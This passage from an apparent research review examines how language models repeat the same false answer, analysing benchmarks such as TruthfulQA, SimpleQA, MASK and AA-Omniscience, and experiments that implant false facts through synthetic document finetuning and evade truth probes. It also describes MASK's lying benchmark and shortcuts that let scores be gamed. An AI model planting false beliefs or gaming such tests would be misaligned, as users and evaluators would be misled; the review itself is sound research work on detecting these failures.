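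If the trend in Llama and Qwen extends to frontier models, they make far fewer errors on questions like those in TriviaQA, and a larger share of those errors is consistent, but this is a long extrapolation. Althoubi found that step-by-step reasoning also reduced errors but made the remaining ones more likely to match.

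## What misconception and factuality benchmarks can show

Sets of trivia and science questions elicit consistent falsehoods from a model only by accident. A misconception benchmark collects questions that many people get wrong in the same way, so it ought to elicit more of these falsehoods. But most benchmarks record only one answer per question, which doesn't show whether the model would repeat a wrong answer.

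### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely in the text the model learned from. It contrasts this with an arithmetic error by GPT-3, which gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 × 123 instead of 152,643. Nothing in the training text makes 14,812 a likely answer, so a model that learns the text better should make fewer errors of that kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

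The results matched this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

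Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Lin and colleagues count any answer that avoids a false statement as truthful, including "No comment", so a small model can score well by saying little. To check that the wording of the questions was not the cause, they changed one to three words in each to make an ordinary trivia or common-sense question. Larger models did better on these questions.

A model may learn an imitative falsehood from its training text without repeating it consistently. If a myth and its correction are about equally common in that text, the model may give each about half the time, and agreement-based training would teach it to abstain. The falsehoods that remain after this training are those the model gives almost every time instead of the correction. TruthfulQA's main scores cannot distinguish the two cases because they are based on a single answer at temperature 0.

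Lin and colleagues sampled several answers from GPT-3 to each draft question and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The sampling filter keeps questions that GPT-3 always gets wrong as well as those it gets wrong only occasionally.

### What happened to the scores

The 2021 scores are out of date. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models often scored highest and that, even without post-training, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. It judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance on a new two-option version.

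TruthfulQA's creators made the two-option version because models could do well on the older multiple-choice format by picking the odd one out. That format listed one correct answer with several incorrect ones, some of which paraphrased one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. Nearly all the models that the creators tested scored higher with two options than with many, which suggests that the models had not been using this shortcut.

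The new version also has a shortcut, which lets a model score above chance using only the style of the answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. That is natural in a test of myths, where the right answer is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern and released the other 476, on which the classifier does barely better than guessing.

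They also note that 68.9% was above the top score of 66.9% on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. That top score came from an 8-billion-parameter model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of how frontier models perform.

Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or out of date. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes a manual check that changed 238 of the 817 entries. In the online discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the benchmark's creators acknowledged that it contains mistakes, as almost all such benchmarks do.

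The two-option format can also miss falsehoods that a model consistently gives in answer to open questions, the kind users mostly ask. A model that always says "aluminum" when asked an open question might still choose magnesium when it sees both names, because recognising a true answer is easier than producing one.

### Newer tests of misconceptions

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether each of 50 statements was true, such as "We only use 10% of our brains." Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of them, Llama-3.3-70B 22% and GPT-4o 24%. In earlier results, people accepted 51% and 63%. However, every statement counts as false, so a model that always answered "False" would get a perfect score. Models also accepted more myths when the prompt began "I truly believe", so some of these errors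 are consistent only when the question is asked in a particular way.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about autism. The study tested 178 people in Spain and the May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 18 myths and 10 facts, and reported error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. The comparison looks unreliable, because the human results for each statement average about 24% errors. The reported 36.2% is closer to the average rate at which people agreed with the statements, true and false together, which is about 37%. If the reported error rates actually measure agreement, a model could look worse by correctly accepting more of the facts.

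Other benchmarks place the misconception inside a request for help. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 such queries from technical forums and everyday advice, such as "How do I parse XML with regex?", which wrongly assumes that regex is suited to parsing XML. The best models identified the misconception at most 63% of the time, compared with 79% to 90% for people. The same models overwhelmingly selected replies that addressed what the user needed when given ready-made options, but they often failed to write such replies themselves.

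In medicine, *Cancer-Myth* (2025) turns common myths about cancer into 585 patient questions that assume the myths are true. *MedRedFlag* (2026) uses real health questions with false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the false assumption in 88% of cases but also went along with it in 73%. If both figures cover the same replies, at least 61% did both.

A model that goes along with a mistake in a patient's question may still answer correctly when asked about the fact directly, so these failures overlap only partly with consistent falsehoods. Agreement-based training on direct questions would then reveal no error. If the training used the patient's question instead, ten replies could all agree because they repeat the patient's mistake.

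### Benchmarks of obscure facts

Other benchmarks test whether models answer the questions they can get right and decline the rest. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA. Its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, have short, undisputed answers. A question was included only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

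GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined about 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o has the higher summary score, 38.4 to 35.0, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. If each correct answer instead adds one point and each error subtracts one, Claude scores higher, with −7.2 points per 100 questions compared with −22.6 for GPT-4o.

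*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 prompts based on the original SimpleQA, cleaned to address wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven mix of topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 55.6 on the summary measure.

AA-Omniscience adopts the one-point penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 expert-level questions to each model and told it to answer only if confident. Their index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, this corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. They also report a hallucination rate,

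incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined),

which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not get fully right. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of all its answers were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had a lower accuracy, 36%, but came first with an index of 4.8 because it declined more often.

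Benchmarks like these are good for detecting guesswork. Few people hold any belief about who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, so there is no popular wrong answer for a model to repeat. A model can score much higher by declining such questions without correcting any of its misconceptions. Its wrong answers to these questions can still be consistent, though, because it may repeat the same guess each time, as in Chauhan's PopQA results.

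Wei and colleagues also tested whether answers a model gives more often are more likely to be correct. They asked each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers, and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was correct. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four OpenAI models. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly equaled frequency.

This is good evidence that agreement among a model's answers helps indicate whether they are correct on obscure facts, and it fits the semantic calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues later found in base models. It is weaker evidence about unanimous answers, because Wei and colleagues sorted the questions by frequency into 30 groups averaging about 144 questions each, and the top group may include answers that were not unanimous. The questions were also of a kind on which a model tends to give varying answers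 when it doesn't know the right one.

### Consistent falsehoods in MASK

MASK, the lying benchmark by Ren and colleagues introduced earlier, is unusual in asking a model for the same fact several times. It scores honesty and accuracy separately, and the main possible results for each of its 1,500 examples are:

| Answers to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
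| Consistently true | True | Honest | Accurate |
| Consistently true | False | Lie | Accurate |
| Consistently false | The same falsehood | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Consistently false | True | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief, so not a lie | No belief |

A model that always says "aluminum" belongs in the third row. It would count as lying only if it named magnesium under pressure. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a consistent falsehood counts in the model's favour. That is reasonable for a test of lying, but a developer who reports only the honesty score leaves out consistent falsehoods altogether.

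The accuracy results are more useful here because they roughly measure how often a model is consistently wrong. An answer counts as a belief only if the model keeps giving it under repeated questioning, so an inaccurate belief is a consistent falsehood. Ren and colleagues found that highly capable models tended to have an accuracy above 70%. Their share of consistent falsehoods was therefore generally below 30%, since the answers that weren't accurate also included refusals and inconsistent answers.

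Three neutral questions are a lenient test of consistency. A model that gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time will give it three times in a row in about half of all attempts (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) if its answers are independent. MASK's two indirect questions make the test stricter, but only for yes-or-no propositions. So in a larger sample, some of the inaccurate beliefs would turn out to be inconsistent errors.

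### Errors that repetition exposes

Repeated questioning can also reveal errors that a single try misses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times.

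GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, but it scored 92.4% when it had to answer each of the four variants in a family correctly four times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, so a model with an independent 1% chance of error on each would get all 16 right only 85% of the time.

On average across the models, about half the shortfall in the stricter score came from prompts that a model got wrong in all six tries, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Repeating each prompt reveals the inconsistent failures, but an agreement score would miss the prompts a model always got wrong if its six wrong answers were the same.

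The published scores also show how often trying again helps. Kelly and colleagues report the chance that one try is right (pass@1) and the chance that at least one of four is right (pass@4). If a first try fails, the chance that three more also fail is

(1 − pass@4) / (1 − pass@1).

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, this share is 16.4 / 31.3, or 52%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 2.1 / 2.2, or about 95%, although that model got only about a dozen prompts wrong. The other 16 models fall between 56% and 71%. So when one of these models gets a prompt wrong, it usually also gets it wrong on all three further tries.

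These percentages are upper limits on the share of consistent falsehoods, since a model that miscounts the mugs four times may give four different numbers. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images rather than from false beliefs about the world. Still, the percentages are among the few figures on repeated failure in models from late 2026, and they give no reason to think the problem has gone away.

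### Why one score hides the blind spot

Two models can have the same accuracy and hallucination rate even if one model's errors all vary between attempts and the other's are all consistent. Agreement-based training could remove nearly all of the first model's errors and almost none of the second's. Running a benchmark once doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Jackson and colleagues justify using a single run by showing that a model's index barely changed over ten repetitions. But with 6,000 questions, the total stays steady even if the model guesses differently each time.

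Scores that penalise errors can make the training look more complete than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, ideal training removed every error except the 60 consistent falsehoods. By the AA-Omniscience formulas, the hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 12% and the index would rise from 24 to 44, but neither score shows that the remaining errors are all consistent falsehoods.

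### A test for the blind spot

The experiment outlined earlier, which sorts questions by agreement and correctness before abstention training, could be a better test if its results also included how often the most common answer is wrong at each level of agreement. The questions should be open-ended and cover both misconceptions and obscure facts. They should be new, because TruthfulQA has been public since 2021 and developers may have trained on it. Sampling should use temperature 1 and the prompt that users will get.

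The developer keeps these questions out of the training set and asks them again afterwards. With 20 samples per question, invented results might look like this:

| Agreement before training | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Right answers declined after training | Wrong answers declined after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 20 | 500 | 60 | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 to 19 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
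| Under 15 | 40 | 240 | 86% | 90% | 95% |

Accuracy on answered questions would rise from 62% to 84%, but the model would decline its consistent falsehoods no more often than its unanimous correct answers (top row). Those falsehoods would make up 57 of the 97 remaining errors, compared with 60 of 380 before.

The error rate at full agreement is the most important number in the table and the easiest to get wrong. Mistakes in the answer key tend to inflate it, because a model that gives the right answer every time is marked wrong every time if the reference answer is faulty. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are faulty. At that rate, about 15 of the 500 unanimous correct answers in the table would count as consistent falsehoods, so someone should check every unanimous error by hand. With 60 errors in 560 unanimous answers, the 95% confidence interval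 runs from about 8% to 13%. With only 50 unanimous answers, the interval would be too wide to be very informative.

Three comparisons would help to interpret the results after training. The first is with the untrained model answering the questions a second time, because some answers that were unanimous by luck will vary. The second is with a model trained to decline the same number of questions chosen at random, which shows how much of the change is general caution. The third is with a model trained with an answer key. If it declines many more of the 60 falsehoods than the agreement-trained model while keeping as many of the 500 correct answers, the agreement-trained model missed those falsehoods because it had no labels. If it declines no more of them, the model probably cannot tell these falsehoods from things it knows, and better labels on other questions will not help.

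## Where consistent falsehoods come from

How a model learned a falsehood may affect whether any method can distinguish it from the facts the model has learned. Training text can supply the wrong answer, and post-training can increase the model's confidence in it. Researchers have also implanted falsehoods, which allows a more controlled test than relying on naturally occurring ones.

### Repetition and association in the training text

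The simplest source is an error that the training text repeats, as with the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA. But a model can also learn a false answer from text that contains no errors. If most people in its training text with surnames ending in "-kov" were born in Russia, it may consistently give Russia as the birthplace of a Petkov born in Bulgaria.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined each attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained small models on 10,000 of the biographies, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about those people and to say "I don't know" about strangers. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about strangers who had not appeared in the fine-tuning,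 and they recalled less about the people they had read about. Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help. Probes and detectors based on token probabilities also got worse as ρ rose.

A well-calibrated model can still fail this way. At ρ = 0.9, a calibrated model assigns a probability of about 90% to the answer suggested by the surname for every stranger, including the nearly one in ten for whom that answer is false. Ten samples will then all give that answer about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified class of models. If a pattern holds for 99% of the examples in some region, a model in this class that fits its training data and still generalises well becomes highly confident about every new example there, including the exceptions.

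The experiment on real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, used questions from SimpleQA and took the most common of ten answers to each. It measured how strongly the things named in the question and the answer are associated on Wikipedia, by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. If the question's subject appears in 80 articles and the answer in 40, with 20 in common, the overlap is 20/100, or 20%. Agreement among the ten answers rose with this overlap.

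That result directly links frequency to agreement, but it is a correlation and covers right answers as well as wrong ones. A right answer probably shares many articles with its question too, so some of the extra agreement may reflect knowledge. The detector results are stronger evidence. On two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, every detector became worse at separating right from wrong answers as the overlap rose, and in the highest of five overlap groups most were barely better than guessing.

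Frequency also affects whether the model has learned the right answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of relevant training documents. A model therefore learns a rarely mentioned fact only weakly, and can replace it with a similar but more famous one. In an example from *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes the entrepreneur Elon Ganor, but the model's probability concentrates on Elon Musk. The aluminum answer may have a similar origin, since writing about lightweight structures probably mentions aluminum far more often than magnesium, but this is a guess. *When the Wrong Key Wins* points out that frequency does not explain why a model can answer simple questions about some facts correctly but pick the wrong name when a longer prompt combines them.

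### What post-training adds

A base model that has learned a misleading association need not be certain of it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, argue that post-training supplies much of the certainty. They compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and defined its confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities,

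(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

They called an error confident if this was at least 95%, so a three-token answer could qualify with a total probability as low as 0.95³, or about 86%. The last two columns below follow from the paper's counts of confident right and wrong answers.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
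| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Part of the 10- to 35-fold increase occurs because post-trained models are confident more often, including when they are right. The error rate among confident answers, which is a better measure of the blind spot, rose three- to tenfold. The base models' rates are about what we would expect from calibrated models, which is consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues.

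The wrong answers probably predate post-training. Huang and colleagues had two people check 500 confident errors, and they confirmed that 493 were false. In 44% of the sample, the model gave an answer closely related to the right one, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of a spy novel. In another 32%, it gave a better-known example, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan. These errors look like associations learned from text, although the paper did not measure how frequent those associations are.

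Confident errors are not necessarily consistent, so Huang and colleagues also sampled ten more answers to these questions at temperature 0.7. They report that 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's were "rigid", meaning that the samples repeated the same false answer. At temperature 1, these rates fell to 44.1% and 49.5%, respectively.

It is unclear whether "rigid" means that all ten samples matched. The average entropy of Mistral-7B's ten answers was 0.78. If all ten matched for 68.4% of the errors, those errors would have zero entropy and the rest would have to average 2.47 nats, which is above the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. If 68.4% is the average share of samples that repeated the falsehood, it is surprisingly low for answers with such high token probabilities. The experiment therefore supports a large overlap between confident errors and consistent falsehoods, but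 does not establish its exact size.

The paper also reports that semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on post-trained ones. Post-training alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because Tan and colleagues also tested post-trained models, and semantic entropy scored 0.88 on those models' scattered errors. Semantic entropy should score near 0.5 on a test restricted to confident answers. In such a test, Huang and colleagues found that agreement scored 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the models' token probabilities scored higher, at 0.69 and 0.73, so the models' token probabilities showed uncertainty about some of these errors that sampling did not reveal.

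#### Weights or chat format

Post-trained models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that show whose turn it is, and this format alone could change their confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore also gave three of the models only the question followed by "A:", without the markers.

| Confident errors | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
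| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

In the plain format, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) So changes to the weights raise confidence in errors. But the paper's claim that they account for the vast majority of the increase is too strong, because removing the chat format eliminated 47% of Mistral-7B's confident errors, 59% of Qwen3-8B's and 83% of Llama-3-8B's. The control is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the post-trained models' plain prompt had none. The multiples are rough too, since Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose tenfold in this experiment and 35-fold in the main comparison.

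*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar control on the base and post-trained versions of six models. It uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Post-training widened the gap by 13.1 percentage points in the plain format, and the chat format added only 2.7 more. Both studies therefore trace the problem to the weights, but they differ on how much the format matters. The tasks may explain the difference, because choosing among four letters leaves little room for the format to change the answer.

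After post-training, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 points on MMLU but fell by 8 to 11 points in the main comparison by Huang and colleagues. The drop may be partly due to the worked examples that helped their base models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, models rated the same answer 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared in their own turn, with the size of the difference depending on how the researchers asked. A self-assessment detector that has a model rate its own previous reply would have the same bias.

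Neither result on MMLU involves repeated sampling, but the semantic entropy figures for Mistral-7B in *HACK* do, and they also point to post-training.

#### When the certainty appears

TÜLU 3 is a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released the model from each intermediate stage. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors increased at every stage of post-training, including the last, which rewarded correct answers. They counted 63 in the base model, 258 after fine-tuning on example answers, 621 after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 8%, then 12% and 13%.

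They also used the logit lens to find where in the network the certainty forms. This method applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers to show which token would score highest at each layer. In Mistral-7B, the top two tokens had nearly equal scores through the first 85% of the layers. The gap then grew to more than 4 points, which makes the leading token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. Confident right answers showed the same late jump, so it can't be used to identify errors. The paper concludes that the earlier layers give no warning, but its own probes separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 at layer 16 of 32, which suggests otherwise.

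#### Limiting the push towards certainty

DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let Δ be how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss is

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and β is a constant. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always gains something by widening the gap, even on subjects the model knows nothing about. Huang and colleagues replace βΔ with min(βΔ, M), which stops the push once βΔ reaches the limit M. The limit is at most 3.8, and it is lower for questions on which the original model was less certain.

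By that stage the push is already weak. Its strength is proportional to σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.02 when βΔ is 3.8. The limit should therefore matter only in long training, and the results for Mistral-7B bear this out:

| Confident errors | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the limit | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 pass through the data | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
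| After 8 passes | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| After 10 passes | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The model already made 1,615 confident errors before this training began, and the limit removed few of them. It mostly prevented new ones. It also preserved accuracy, which was 47.6% after eight passes, compared with 43.8% for ordinary DPO. Among confident answers, agreement became somewhat better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 instead of 0.51. On Qwen3-8B, which had the largest increase in the main comparison, ordinary DPO caused no runaway growth in certainty and the limit made no difference. An unlimited preference loss is therefore one plausible contributor, but something else must explain much of the rise.

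### Falsehoods implanted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly what training text led a model to consistently answer "aluminum", or whether the model has also stored the right answer. When researchers implant a falsehood, they know what text they used and how the same model answered before. They can also implant true facts in the same way for comparison. If the model then repeats the falsehood in every sample, they can test whether any method other than checking agreement between samples detects it.

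The main technique for implanting false facts in a model is synthetic document finetuning, which Anthropic researchers described in April 2025. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the text.

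The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Most of them affected more than the model's direct answers. For instance, a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F could use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

#### Under questioning

Slocum and colleagues told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. The models still gave the implanted answer almost as often. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the falsehood over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The models usually held their position and often tried to persuade Claude. Models given the false fact only in a prompt often gave it up. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), special training made models more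 likely to accept facts from a prompt, but they still gave in to pushback more easily than models trained on documents.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and used four methods to make it think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced the false answers either. In one case the model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

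The obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. Ten sampled answers to the physics problem might all agree, but a differently framed question would reveal the conflict.

#### Under probes

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted falsehoods and the facts they replaced. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probe mostly classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. A developer who relied on this probe to check unanimous answers would have missed most of the implanted falsehoods.

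They then ran a harder test on Llama-3.1-8B, using 20 false facts and 20 true ones that they had implanted, and 20 facts that they had not. They trained probes on labelled examples from 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. So labelled examples of implanted falsehoods help a probe find others, but they help least when the falsehood is believable.

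#### How far the results carry over

The implantation experiments also strengthen the case that repetition in training text can create a settled falsehood. The false answers typically emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Stating the claim more directly and consistently helped to implant it, but attributing it to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all made no difference. The probability the model assigned to the false option before this training explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures. However, half of the text in this training supported a single claim, whereas ordinary training text usually contains corrections as well as errors.

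Slocum and colleagues did not train their models to abstain, so the most direct test of the blind spot has yet to be run. The before-and-after comparison outlined earlier could use equal numbers of implanted true and false facts, once the model repeats both kinds in every sample.

Implanted falsehoods may still be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which researchers can use to identify the subject. The harder probe test partly controls for this by including implanted true facts, which a probe that merely recognised synthetic training would also flag. But the synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe exploited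 this. A probe that detects the 450°F cake falsehood this way would have no similar cue for the aluminum one.

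## What happens when agreement itself is rewarded

Agreement-based abstention training measures agreement once, before training changes the model, and then keeps the labels fixed. Other methods measure it again at every training step and reward the model for giving consistent answers. The model can then increase its reward by making its answers more alike, whether or not they become more accurate.

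The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. As *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model answers a question many times, typically 64, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The updated model then answers again, and a new vote sets a new label. The method needs no answer key, so developers can train the model on the same questions it will be tested on.

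### Two rounds with a false majority

Suppose a model names aluminum as the lightest structural metal 60% of the time and magnesium 40%. This is a scattered error with a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats. Abstention training with a threshold of 0.5 would teach the model to say "I don't know".

In a typical first round of ten samples under TTRL, six are "aluminum" and four are "magnesium", so "aluminum" becomes the label. The rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, as in FiSCoRe, gives each "aluminum" sample +0.82 and each "magnesium" sample −1.22. The update makes "magnesium", the correct answer, less likely.

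How much less likely depends on the learning rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round doubles the odds of the label against the other answer. The first round then raises the odds of "aluminum" from 3:2 to 3:1. In the second round, about eight samples are "aluminum", so it becomes the label again and its odds rise to 6:1.

| | Aluminum | Magnesium | Chance that ten samples all say "aluminum" |
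| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 0.6% |
| After round 1 | 75% | 25% | 6% |
| After round 2 | 86% | 14% | 21% |

The model also becomes less likely to correct itself. With 64 samples, "magnesium" has about a 4% chance of winning the first vote outright, but only about a one in 200,000 chance of winning the second.

If all ten samples say "aluminum" from the start, they all earn 1, which equals the average, so every score is zero and the question has no effect on the model. TTRL therefore mostly leaves existing consistent falsehoods unchanged and turns scattered errors, including errors that abstention training could have caught, into new consistent falsehoods.

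### Why the method caught on

The same process strengthens a correct answer that starts with 60% of the samples. On mathematics problems this happens often enough to produce large gains. Liao and colleagues give these accuracies for MATH-500 and for AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems:

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after TTRL | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after TTRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
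| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% | 15.8% | 32.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0% | 13.3% | 43.9% | 61.6% |

Some of this improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, which was 2,560 tokens here. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and a limit of 10,240 tokens. The model solved 38.9% of the AIME 2025 problems before any such training and 50.9% after TTRL.

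The gains also carry over to new problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained with the correct answers.

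Majority voting can teach a model because the vote is often more accurate than a single sample. Training on the vote brings the accuracy of the model's individual answers closer to that of the vote, but only while the vote is more accurate than they are.

### False majorities

An average over all problems can hide damage to some of them. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem separately during TTRL. They found that 44.5% of problems were solvable before training and stayed so, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% were newly learned. The damage was greatest in the weakest model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse and 0.2% were newly learned, while for Qwen3-4B the figures were 0.8% and 0.4%.

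Lin and colleagues say the degraded problems went from correct to incorrect, which seems too strong. They report that the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had become wrong every time on 53.8% of the problems, its accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. It must have lost only part of its accuracy on many of them.

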